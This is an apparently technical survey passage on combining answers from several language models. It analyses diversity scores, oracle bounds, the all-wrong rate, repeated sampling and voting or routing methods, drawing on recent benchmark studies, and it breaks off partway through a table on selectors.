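Even on questions with right answers, common diversity scores partly measure how inaccurate the models are. If two models make independent errors, exactly one of them is right on 18% of questions when both are 90% accurate, and on 48% when both are 60% accurate. The second pair looks much more diverse, although the error correlation is zero for both pairs.

Kim sets out the algebra behind this. Let disagreement be the share of questions that exactly one of two models gets right, and joint failure the share that both get wrong. Every joint failure adds one error to each model, and every disagreement adds an error to only one of them, so

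1 − mean accuracy = joint failure + ½ × disagreement.

A third score, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that the two models do not both get right. It is the sum of disagreement and joint failure, and substituting the first identity gives

strict diversity = 2 × (1 − mean accuracy) − joint failure.

The same identities hold for larger groups when each score is an average over pairs. If mean accuracy is fixed, reducing joint failure by one percentage point always raises disagreement by two points, so the three scores contain the same information. When mean accuracy varies, the scores can mostly reflect differences in it. Across Kim's groups of three, the rank correlation between strict diversity and the average error rate was 0.991 on MMLU-Pro, 0.988 on TruthfulQA and 0.967 on MuSiQue.

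This can reverse the apparent effect of diversity. On MMLU-Pro, groups that disagreed more gained less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.69. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the average member, the correlation became +0.29. The correlation also reversed on TruthfulQA, but it stayed slightly negative on MuSiQue.

Error correlation takes accuracy into account, but its highest possible value depends on how close the models' accuracies are. Suppose one model is 90% accurate, another is 60% accurate, and the weaker one fails on every question the stronger one misses. Their error correlation is only 0.41, even though the weaker model corrects none of the stronger one's errors. Two models that are both 90% accurate and have the same error correlation would each correctly answer 53% of the questions the other misses.

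*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) therefore divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. If the stronger model has accuracy p, the weaker one has accuracy q and the adjusted correlation is φ, the share of questions on which the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong is

q(1 − p)(1 − φ).

For the unequal pair, φ is 1 and the share is zero. For the equal pair, φ is 0.41 and the share is 5.3%.

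## What an oracle over several models says about achievable accuracy

Adding a second model to a stronger one can raise accuracy by at most the share of questions that only the second model gets right. For larger groups, the limit depends on the all-wrong rate, β, which is the share of questions on which every collected answer is wrong.

### The bound and the oracle gain

Suppose a system collects one answer from each of several models and returns one of those answers. It must be wrong whenever every model is wrong, so if that happens on a fraction β of questions, its accuracy is at most 1 − β. The oracle reaches this bound because it returns a right answer whenever any model gives one. The bound applies to votes, to routers (which pick one model for each question) and to cascades (which run a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first answer seems unreliable).

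The best single model's errors are of two kinds: questions that every model gets wrong, and questions that at least one other model gets right. The oracle corrects all of the second kind and none of the first, so

oracle gain = P(best model wrong) − β.

A low β therefore does not guarantee a large gain. In June 2026, Chen tested 15 models on a mix of mostly easy tests and on the harder MMLU-Pro. The all-wrong rate was almost the same on both, 3.3% on the easy mix and 3.0% on MMLU-Pro. The best model's error rate was 7.7% on the easy mix and 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, so the oracle gained 4.4 points on the first and 12.0 on the second.

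The bound covers only the answers already collected, so a system can exceed it in three ways. It can draw more samples from the same models, since a model that failed once may succeed on another try. It can add a new model. It can also write an answer that none of the models gave. Suppose a question asks for the combined population of two cities, and each of two models gets a different city's figure right and the other wrong. Both totals are wrong, but a program that reads both drafts could add the two correct figures. Chen's subtitle lists mixture-of-agents among the methods that the bound limits, but an aggregator that writes its own answer can exceed it.

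### Why pairwise correlations do not determine β

Researchers often report the average error correlation between pairs of models, but this average does not determine how often all the models in a larger group are wrong on the same question. Suppose models X, Y and Z are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of X and Y are independent. Each row of the table then covers a quarter of the questions. The last two columns show two possible error patterns for Z.

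| X | Y | Z, if β = 0 | Z, if β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| right | right | right | wrong |

In both patterns, Z is wrong on half the questions. Z and X are both wrong on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent, and so are Z and Y. But all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in one pattern and a quarter of them in the other. If Z's errors are instead independent of X and Y taken together, like a third coin toss, β is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

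Every pair has an error correlation of zero in all three cases, so the formula for the effective number of models gives three each time. The results are very different, though:

| β | Oracle accuracy | Majority vote, two-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

The vote is most accurate when the oracle is least accurate. When β is zero, two models are wrong together on three quarters of the questions and outvote the third. When β is 1/4, half of the wrong votes fall on the quarter of questions that all three models miss. On every other question, only one model is wrong, and the other two outvote it.

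Chen uses the two extreme cases to prove that no statistic based only on pairs can determine β for three or more models. Adding models with independent errors extends the proof to groups of any size. The only way to find β is to count the questions that every model gets wrong.

### Measurements on up to 67 models

Chen made this count for pools ranging from small downloadable models to some of the strongest available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The programming problems came from contests, and a program ran each solution against a set of tests.

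| | MATH-500 | Programming contests | GPQA Diamond, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Oracle accuracy | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Questions all models got wrong | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0–8.1% | 2.6–17.6% | 0–2.8% |

For about two thirds of the MATH-500 questions that the best model missed, at least one other model was right. The same was true for a little over half of the programming problems it missed.

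The 67 MATH-500 models all failed together more often than their pairwise correlations would predict. Chen made the prediction with the hidden-score model that Turkmen and colleagues used for their error floor, in which an AI model gets a question wrong when its hidden score falls below a threshold. Chen estimated the correlation between hidden scores for every pair of models, then simulated the whole pool. The simulation gave a β of 2.3%, compared with the observed 5.2%. A simpler version with one average correlation of 0.78 gave 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times that prediction (90% interval, 1.7 to 3.4).

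The predicted β depends heavily on the type of correlation. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong marks, 0.53, instead of the correlation between hidden scores. It predicted a β of only 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high.

The gap between prediction and observation grew with the size of the pool. It was zero for pairs, and the ratio rose steadily to about 2.5 for all 67 models. Chen explains this with a model in which every system fails on a share π of the questions and fails independently, with probability α₀, on the rest. For m models,

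β = π + (1 − π)α₀^m.

If π is 5% and α₀ is 15%, β is 7.1% for two models and 5.0% for five, and adding more models hardly changes it. But in the hidden-score model, β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows, unless the scores are perfectly correlated.

But every model may fail the same question because the answer key is wrong or the grading program can't recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, rather than because the models share a gap in knowledge. On MATH-500, the simulation predicts seven or eight all-wrong questions and Chen found 17, so nine or ten faulty questions would account for the entire excess. The programming result is less vulnerable to this problem because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grader accepted a published solution. The all-wrong rate there was 1.7 times the prediction from the full set of pairwise correlations, but that is a difference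 of only about two problems.

Chen's MATH-500 scores also look too low. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models, and five of them, with eight or nine billion parameters each, scored between 93.4% and 94.6% on MATH-500. Each of the five alone nearly matched the 94.8% that Chen's oracle reached with 67 models. Chen used only the 330 problems that every model had answered, limited the length of the answers and left out models built purely for extended reasoning, any of which could have lowered the scores. The 94.8% is therefore a ceiling only for the answers in Chen's data, and the same models might well exceed it if allowed longer answers.

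### How precisely β can be measured

The intervals in the table are wide because all-wrong questions are rare. Chen calculated them with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower end of the MATH-500 interval, 3.0%, is the value of β at which a test of 330 questions would have 17 or more all-wrong questions only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, 8.1%, is the value at which such a test would have 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

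When a test has no all-wrong questions, the chance of that result is (1 − β)^n for n questions, and setting it equal to 0.025 gives the upper end of the confidence interval for β. With n = 130, this is the 2.8% in the GPQA column. Showing that β is below 1% in this way would require about 370 questions without a joint failure.

Chen proposes using the lower end to decide whether an ensemble is worth building. If β is at least β_low, no selector can beat the best model by more than

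(1 − β_low) − accuracy of the best model.

This gives 13.4 points for MATH-500, which rules out very little. For GPQA, the lower end is zero, so the limit is the best model's error rate, 15.4 points. The calculation is more useful when the best model is close to the ceiling. On the easy mix it gives 5.8 points, and a company could stop there if a gain of that size would not cover the cost of running 15 models.

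The limit depends on the test questions being a random sample of those the system will face. The calculation also takes the best model's accuracy as known, but with 330 questions that figure is uncertain by about four points in either direction. Chen describes the calculation as costing nothing, which is true only for someone who has already collected and graded every model's answers.

### Guessing in multiple-choice tests

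A large pool of models can reach high oracle accuracy on multiple-choice questions by guessing. If each model independently picks one of four options at random, the probability that at least one of N models is right is 1 − 0.75^N. This is 76% for five models, 94% for ten and 99.4% for 18. With 52 models, the chance that all of them are wrong is about one in three million.

The oracle counts each lucky guess as a success, but a selector cannot identify which guesses were lucky, so part of the 15.4-point oracle gain on GPQA may be unachievable. A stricter count would reduce this problem by requiring a model to be right in all four rotations of the options, as in one of Ali's analyses. A random guesser would then pass only once in 256 attempts, and at least one of 52 guessers would pass about 18% of the time.

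To test the effect of the multiple-choice format, Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to answer 79 GPQA questions in their own words. All 18 failed on 10 of the questions, giving a β of 12.7% (95% interval, 6.2% to 22.0%), whereas each of these questions had been answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the best model's from 91% to 77%. Guessing may not explain the whole drop, because options also let a model recognise an answer it could not have produced, or rule out the other three.

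Some of the difference in β could come from the size of the pool, which fell from 52 models to 18 when the format changed. Hard questions often have a tempting wrong option, which can make models less accurate than random guessing. If each model independently picks the right option only 5% of the time, all 18 models miss it 40% of the time, while all 52 miss it only 7% of the time. Pool size would hardly matter if models guessed at random, since at least one of 18 would almost certainly be right. Counting joint failures among the same 11 models in both formats would settle whether pool size contributed to the difference.

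The free-response figure also depends on the grading. A panel of five language models judged by majority vote whether each answer matched the reference. Requiring all five judges to accept an answer would raise β to 24.1%, and requiring only one would lower it to 3.8%. Even 3.8% is above the multiple-choice figure. Chen also left out 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model gave no usable answer. The models that answered those questions did much worse on them than on the others, so the true rate is probably higher than 12.7%.

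### How oracle accuracy grows with samples

If p is a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all questions. One more sample raises pass@k by the average of p(1 − p)^k, which is never negative but shrinks as k grows. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions on which p is above zero. In the earlier four-question example, this limit is 75% for model A alone, and adding model B doesn't raise it because neither model can solve question 4.

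Progress towards the limit can be slow. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one right answer. Tests usually include questions with widely varying chances of being solved, so pass@k often keeps rising long after the easy questions are solved. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) sometimes drew thousands of samples per problem. On a set of real software faults, the share with at least one correct fix rose from 15.9% with one sample from a DeepSeek model to 56% with 250.

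The same reasoning shows when the next try should go to a different model. The questions left after k failures are mostly ones that the first model finds hard. Suppose a strong model is always right on 60% of questions and right 10% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 64%. A second sample from this model raises oracle accuracy to 67.6%, while a sample from a weaker model that is right 30% of the time on every question raises it to 74.8%. The strong model would need five samples in total to do as well. The weaker model's advantage would disappear if it found the same questions as hard as the strong model does.

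An oracle over nine models has nine chances to be right on each question, so comparing it with one answer from the best model exaggerates the value of having different models. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an oracle's gain is luck. Across five collections of questions, their oracles were 11.4 to 37.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. For one collection of 5,000 questions, mostly reading comprehension, they drew ten answers from each of nine models and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were right. This stricter rule lowered oracle accuracy only slightly, from 82.7% to 81.7%.

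Most of the questions counted as correct in that oracle's score therefore had at least one model that reliably answered them correctly. This rules out luck in individual samples as the main source of the gain, though a model that guesses the same option every time can still be reliably right by chance. The result does not show how many of these questions the best model would have solved at least once in its own ten samples.

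### Fifteen tries against five

Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, tested several models on the same 181 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer requires linking at least two facts. Three models each answered five times at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate run, eight models each answered once at a temperature near zero.

| Answers collected | Tries | At least one right |
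|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 | 21.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning+ | 5 | 29.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 33.2% |
| Eight models, one answer each | 8 | 31.5% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning+ | 10 | 38.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning+ | 10 | 44.8% |
| All three models | 15 | 46.4% |

The ten-try figures follow from Jourlin's counts of the questions that only one of the three models solved: 15 for GPT-OSS, 7 for Phi-4-Reasoning+ and 3 for Phi-4.

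Jourlin compares 46.4% from 15 tries with 33.2% from five, and presents the difference as evidence that different models add something that repeated samples can't. GPT-OSS was right on 17.7% of the questions with one answer and had at least one right answer on 33.2% with five, so it would very likely have scored higher with 15. If its chance of success varies across questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve that often suits such data, these two figures imply a little over 40% for 15 samples. On this rough estimate, most of the difference comes from the extra tries, and using different models adds perhaps three to five points.

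The existing data should allow a direct comparison. Jourlin repeated the five-sample experiment five times, so each of the three models answered every question 25 times. The published results give the average for each set of five, which was 33.5% for GPT-OSS.

Eight different models with one answer each did slightly worse than five samples from GPT-OSS. That comparison is also unfair, because five of the eight models answered at most 11% of the questions correctly. For two of these five, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, the grading program apparently could not read 77% and 81% of the answers, respectively, so the pool was effectively closer to six models than eight.

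The 181 questions were chosen because one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got them wrong after fine-tuning on each of six different amounts of data. Jourlin calls them "unsolvable" and states at one point that every model failed on them at a temperature near zero, but the eight other models solved 57 of them on the first try. This mistake also inflates the reported benefit of voting. Voting raised GPT-OSS's score from 17.7% to 23.2%, a gain of 5.5 points, but Jourlin measures from zero and reports a gain of 23.2 points.

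The grading required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. More tries give a model more chances to phrase the answer in the expected way, so some of the growth in the table could come from matching the phrasing rather than from better reasoning.

In the same study, a cascade of two models scored 55.2% on the full set of 500 questions, above the 52.0% that Jourlin lists for an oracle over nine models. The cascade drew new samples, so the oracle's limit did not apply to it. The oracle figure is also too low. It matches the fine-tuned model's 203 right answers plus the 57 hard questions that the other eight models solved, which leaves out any remaining questions those eight could have solved.

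### How oracle accuracy grows with models

Adding a model can never lower oracle accuracy, but the gains usually shrink as the pool grows. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from expanding a very small pool to a moderate one. Groups of the most accurate models also had higher oracle accuracy than random groups of the same size, so individual accuracy matters even though the oracle is right whenever any model is.

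Adding models can raise oracle accuracy without making the system more accurate. *OrchSLM* (2026) tested groups drawn from seven small models on science questions. Oracle accuracy kept rising as the groups grew, but the accuracy of a system that chose among the answers typically peaked at three or four models. Each additional model can supply a correct answer the others missed, but it can also add support for a wrong one.

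*RouterEval* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with the number of candidate models if the router is good enough, even when the candidates are weak. The routers in this experiment were simulations. With probability p they used the oracle's choice, and otherwise they picked a model at random, so their expected accuracy was

p × oracle accuracy + (1 − p) × average accuracy.

Suppose the average model is right half the time and the oracle's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% as the pool grows from three models to ten. The accuracy of a simulated router with p = 0.5 then rises from 60% to 67.5%. This calculation assumes that p stays the same as the pool grows, but for a real router, choosing among ten models may be harder than choosing among three.

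A separate team, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, looked for a general formula for this growth. They tested 71 downloadable models on how well they predict text. The measure was loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. For each text, the oracle used whichever model in the group had the lowest loss. With P as the total number of parameters in billions, the fitted curves were

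single models: loss = 1.11/P^0.358 + 2.21

groups of models: loss = 2.02/P^0.350 + 1.25.

The first term shrinks as P grows, so the loss falls toward the second term. At 100 billion parameters, the formulas give a loss of 2.42 for a single model and 1.65 for a group.

Choosing the best model for each text in hindsight lowers the loss even if no model has special strengths. If 71 equally good models had losses that varied randomly from text to text, the lowest would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. The lower floor for groups therefore reflects both real differences between models and the benefit of choosing in hindsight. The floor also applies to text prediction, where a lower loss does not translate directly into a higher share of right answers.

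The comparison between pairs of models is more relevant to diversity. Pairs from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, had a fitted floor of 2.04, while pairs from the same family had one of 2.23, about the same as the 2.21 for single models. It is plausible that mixed pairs have a lower floor, but the team fitted each curve only to the best pairs of each size, and it had 1,979 mixed pairs to choose from, compared with 506 from the same family. A larger selection tends to include better pairs. The fitted floors are also imprecise. An oracle over two models can never do worse than the better of the two, so the true floor for same-family pairs cannot be higher than the one for single models, yet the fitted floor is slightly higher.

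## Which method wins when quality and number of calls are equal

Whether combining different models beats sampling one model repeatedly often depends on what researchers hold fixed. Five conditions matter most: the models' accuracy, the number of answers, the tokens or money spent, the rule for combining answers, and whether researchers choose the best single model using questions separate from the test set.

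### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Combining different models usually suffers when their accuracy is unequal, because the weaker models dilute the strongest one's answers, as they did in the Self-MoA experiments. Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on a mix of easier tests.

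The bias instead favors the pair when a study starts with a weak model and adds a stronger one. The pair will probably beat the weak model, but the strong one might have done as well alone. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* therefore compares each pair with its more accurate member. Using that member alone also avoids the 16 calls to the other model.

Two models that are equally accurate on single answers can differ in accuracy after voting. Suppose one model always gets the same 75% of questions right, while another has a 70% chance of getting each two-option question right. With three votes each, the first still scores 75%, but the second scores 78.4%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in experiments. Rankings also change with the number of tokens each model may write, according to *Who Thinks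 Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), so models matched at one limit may be unequal at another.

Comparing several answers from an ensemble with one answer from the best model gives the ensemble an advantage. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, compared methods across 14 combinations of model and test. Two rounds of debate among five agents beat a single answer by 4.5 points, but a majority vote over five samples, with no debate, beat it by 7.6.

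Methods that produce the same number of answers can differ in cost. In 107 comparisons with recorded prices, *PACE* found that multi-agent systems cost a median of 8.1 times as much as one greedy answer. In 96 comparisons that matched the number of thinking tokens, two multi-agent designs scored 0.7 points lower than single agents on average, though they scored higher in a third of the comparisons. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote among twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much.

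Matching tokens exactly is difficult because the counts that commercial services report are unreliable. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instead gives both sides the same requested budget. It tests Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. At a requested budget of 100 tokens, a sequence of agents beat a single agent by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it wrote 527 visible words to the single agent's 138. At a requested 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7% while writing about half as much as the sequence.

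The combining rule can matter more than diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared two voting rules on the same ensembles. Averaged over ten tests, a strict majority vote scored 72.4% and a plurality vote scored 78.1%. Choosing members for diversity increased the plurality vote's gain by only about one point compared with other groups of similar ability. A strict rule probably penalizes combinations of different models more than repeated samples of one model, because different models give more scattered answers.

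Choosing the best single model by its score on the test questions biases the comparison against the ensemble, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose six models are all 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.42. On a 200-question test, the highest of the six scores will be almost three points above 80% on average, which is as large as many of the gains in dispute.

In the medical comparison, the best of all 495 possible groups of four models scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model, at 3.1 times the cost. That group was picked in hindsight, so a user choosing a group in advance would probably gain less.

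The best single model sometimes beats the ensemble even after correcting for luck in choosing it. In the comparison of voting rules on ten tests, the researchers chose the best model on separate questions, and it scored 84.7%, while plurality voting scored 78.1%.

### Six models of similar accuracy

Chen's June 2026 experiment is the most direct test of different models against repeated samples at similar quality. It compared combining answers from six models, with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, to combining separate samples from the best model. Chen drew nine samples per question so that larger same-model groups would not reuse answers, and estimated the error correlations on a separate part of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model.

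With three answers each, the different models beat repeated samples from one model by an average of 2.7 points over 60 random splits of the data. The lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points.

A simple calculation shows that a lead of about this size is plausible. Suppose that every answerer is 80% accurate, the chance of an error follows a beta distribution across questions, and the system takes a strict majority vote. Three votes raise accuracy to 82.3% with an error correlation of 0.42, but to only 80.2% with a correlation of 0.80. The gap is only 2.1 points despite the large difference in correlation, because three votes can correct only some of the errors that do not coincide.

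The 60 splits show that the lead does not depend on one lucky split, but they are not 60 independent confirmations because they all reuse the same answers. Chen first found a 5.5-point lead from a single favorable split and reports the average instead. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was higher (0.59), the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Chen also compared up to 502 groups of similar accuracy, drawn from nine models. Groups with lower error correlations gained more, as the theory predicts, but the trend was not significant once Chen accounted for the groups' shared members.

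The models were only roughly matched, since the least accurate was 12.5 points below the most accurate. This put the mixed models at a disadvantage, because repeated sampling used only the best one. Chen's study generally picks the best single model by its accuracy on the test questions, which would also favor repeated sampling. These two biases therefore probably don't explain the mixed models' small lead.

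*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports much larger leads for different models on the 2024 AIME: 13.3 points with two answers, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. The same-model score is an average over four models, so average member accuracy is equal on both sides. But this compares the mixed group with repeatedly sampling a model picked at random, not the best one.

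The four models also differed in quality. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered the group's accuracy from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. A user who knew which model was best would have gained less from mixing, or possibly nothing. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

A theoretical argument for combining different models has a similar gap. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares mixed and uniform groups with the same number of agents and derives a minimum amount of useful information that each group should recover. The minimum is higher for the mixed group if its members provide more non-overlapping information. But a higher minimum doesn't guarantee that the mixed group recovers more, and groups with the same number of agents may use different numbers of tokens.

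### ModelSwitch

A separate team, Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, tested a method called ModelSwitch, which divides a fixed number of calls among several models. With n models and a budget of K answers, it works as follows:

1. The system asks the first model, usually the strongest, for K/n answers.
2. If all of these answers agree, the system returns that answer and stops.
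3. If they don't, the system asks the next model for K/n answers and checks them in the same way.
4. If it reaches the last model, it takes a weighted vote over all the answers collected.

Each model's votes get a weight that depends on how much its own answers agree. For a model that has given s answers, the weight is

w = 1/s + (1 − 1/s)(1 − H/H_max).

H is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each answer's share. H_max is the highest entropy possible with that number of different answers. If all the answers agree, w is 1.

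Suppose the first model answers A three times and B twice, the second answers B three times and A twice, and the third answers C five times. A plain vote is a tie, with five votes for each answer. For the first two models, H is 0.97 and H_max is 1, so w is 0.22. For the third, w is 1. A and B each score 1.1 and C scores 5, so the system returns C. With a second weight, set in advance, a stronger model's votes can count up to double, but this weight is 1 for every model when there are only two models.

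With two models, switching saves calls without changing the result. If all K/2 answers from the first model agree, the second model can at most tie, and the system settles ties in favor of the first. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from mixing the models and weighting their votes, which makes the comparison with self-consistency a useful test of mixing.

The main comparison used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with a budget of 16 answers. MathBench contains arithmetic problems, MGSM contains GSM8K problems in ten other languages, and DATE tests symbolic reasoning. The last column follows from the number of calls, since the system uses eight answers if the first model's answers agree and 16 if they don't.

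| Test | Questions | Average answers used | First model's answers all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 9.2 | about 85% |
| MATH | 500 | 10.7 | about 66% |
| MathBench | 300 | 10.5 | about 69% |
| MGSM | 1,000 | 9.4 | about 83% |
| DATE | 396 | 10.6 | about 68% |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 13.4 | about 33% |

ModelSwitch was more accurate than self-consistency with either Gemini or GPT-4o mini on all six tests, and it used 34% fewer answers than the budget allowed. On MathBench, ModelSwitch scored 79.7%, compared with 75.3% for 16 answers from Gemini and 72.7% for 16 from GPT-4o mini. It got 13 more questions right than Gemini did.

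Early stopping can save calls with one model too. Chen and colleagues also tested two versions of self-consistency that stop sampling once the answers agree enough. These used about as few answers as ModelSwitch but were less accurate overall, so the advantage of adding a second model is higher accuracy rather than fewer calls.

On MATH, ModelSwitch reached 81% accuracy with 35 answers, while Gemini reached 79.8% with 512. This fits the argument that more answers cannot correct mistakes a model makes consistently. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2025) describe ModelSwitch as 14 times more efficient, but that probably overstates the saving, because Gemini's accuracy may have levelled off long before 512 answers.

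The largest gain the ModelSwitch team reports comes from a less fair comparison. On MMLU-Pro, three models giving up to 15 answers in total scored 63.2%, which is 10.2 points above the best single model, but that model gave only one answer. The team also set some of the models' weights separately for each test. If they used the test scores to choose those weights, the comparison favors ModelSwitch even more.

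Adding a second model helped more than adding any later one. Chen and colleagues kept the total budget at 16 calls and added models from strongest to weakest. Going from two models to six changed accuracy from 79.7% to 80.0% on MathBench and from 78.6% to 76.4% on DATE. When they reversed the order, six models scored 79.0% on MathBench and 73.2% on DATE. With six models, each gives only two or three answers, so a weak model that goes first can easily repeat a wrong answer by chance and end the process there.

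Mixing also helped when the team replaced voting with a reward model, a program trained to score answers, and returned the highest-scoring answer. With 16 answers, the mixed pair scored 84% on both MATH and MathBench, while the best single model scored 82% on MATH and 81.3% on MathBench. The mixed pair's lead on MathBench was 2.7 points, compared with 4.4 points with voting.

These results show a moderate advantage for combining different models at equal numbers of calls, but they don't show an advantage at equal cost. The weighted vote also slightly confounds the comparison, because weights make no difference when all answers come from one model. Both models date from 2024, and the gains may be smaller for current models, which get few of these questions wrong.

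### When a model writes the final answer

Many systems give the candidate answers to another model, which writes the final answer. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested how much the extra candidates contribute in such a system. The final model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, answered under four conditions:

- **Direct:** it received the question and no candidates.
- **Single-slot:** it received one candidate, with the other places marked as empty.
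- **Duplicate:** it received the same candidate in every place.
- **Multi-candidate:** it received separately generated candidates.

The gain over answering directly has two parts:

multi-candidate − direct = (multi-candidate − control) + (control − direct).

Either the single-slot or the duplicate condition can serve as the control. This choice doesn't affect the total, but it changes the first part, which researchers might attribute to diversity.

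On 100 questions from MultiHopRAG, which require combining facts from several documents, showing candidates from two different models gave accuracy 9.3 points higher than showing one candidate repeatedly. Of that gap, 8.3 points came from the accuracy lost by repeating a candidate. Showing the two models' candidates gave accuracy only 1.0 point higher than showing a single candidate once, and the 95% interval for that difference (−2.3 to 4.7) includes zero.

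Neither combining different models nor sampling one model repeatedly beat answering directly. Repeated samples scored 4.3 points above a repeated candidate but 6.0 points below the direct answer (interval, −11.3 to −0.7). Different models scored 3.0 points below the direct answer (interval, −9.0 to 3.0). The 9.3 points for different models and the 4.3 points for repeated samples are not fairly comparable, because the final model received two candidates in the first case and three in the second.

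Kim also compared two groups of three models on 200 FRAMES questions. The original group was Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger group was Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, run with more reasoning and a much higher token limit.

| Accuracy on FRAMES (%) | Original group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Single-slot | 45.2 | 55.3 |
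| Duplicate | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Multi-candidate | 41.5 | 62.0 |
| Gain over duplicate (points) | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Gain over single-slot (points) | −3.7 | +6.7 |

Diversity appears to help both groups about equally when the control is a repeated candidate. When the control is a single candidate, diversity appears to hurt the original group and help the stronger one.

This may be because the final model tends to follow repeated answers. Only 126 of the original group's 600 candidates were right, compared with 327 of the stronger group's. In an exploratory analysis, repeating a wrong candidate from the original group lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while repeating a right one from the stronger group raised it by 5.8. In a separate experiment, changing how often an answer appeared among mixed candidates changed accuracy by 8.1 points. But repeating wrong candidates from the stronger group made almost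 no difference, so this explanation is incomplete.

The stronger group beat Luna's direct answer by 15.5 points, but most of that gain could come from giving Luna access to a better model rather than from combining models. In an earlier run, Gemini alone scored 61.5% on FRAMES, nearly the same as the 62.0% for all three candidates together. The earlier run used a different setup, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

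The scores are also approximate. Another language model graded answers that did not match the reference exactly, and its grades agreed with human grades on 50 of 60 audited responses. The other ten were correct answers that it had marked wrong.

### Conditions still untested

For questions with short answers, Chen's test and the ModelSwitch experiments support splitting a fixed number of samples among a few models of similar accuracy instead of drawing them all from one. The reported leads are mostly two to five points. Kim's study suggests that this advantage may not hold when a model writes the final answer, especially if that model is more accurate than the candidates.

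None of these experiments tested repeated sampling at its best, because they all used a fixed prompt, and varying the prompt can make a model's errors less correlated across attempts. They also didn't match models on their accuracy after voting. It is unclear whether combining different models would still be more accurate at equal cost, since one more sample from a cheap model may cost far less than an answer from a second, more expensive one.

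The evidence is weaker for numerical estimates and long answers, because neither Talebirad and colleagues nor the Self-MoA experiments on long answers used models matched in quality.

A more decisive test would use one set of questions to choose the best single model, its prompts and a group of models that are about equally accurate after voting. It would then compare the single model with the group on new questions, with the same combining rule and equal spending, at several budgets. If the group leads because of mistakes specific to each model, its lead should persist as the budget grows, because additional samples from one model reduce only its random errors.

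## How much of the oracle's gain a real system recovers

An oracle knows which answer is right, but a real selector has to decide from other information. The share of the oracle gain that a selector recovers is

(selector's accuracy − best single model's accuracy) / oracle gain.

The share is 100% for the oracle, zero for a system that always uses the best single model, and negative for a system that does worse than that model.

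The share of the oracle's gain that a system recovers depends heavily on which single model is the baseline. Jourlin describes a vote among nine models as 35% efficient, measured against a fine-tuned model that scored 40.6% alone. The vote scored 44.6%, but Phi-4, one of the nine, scored 46.2% alone. Measured against Phi-4, the vote lost 1.6 points and so recovered none of the oracle's gain.

Selectors differ mainly in the information they use.

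| Information | Typical selector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often each answer appears | Majority vote | Discards right answers that are in the minority |
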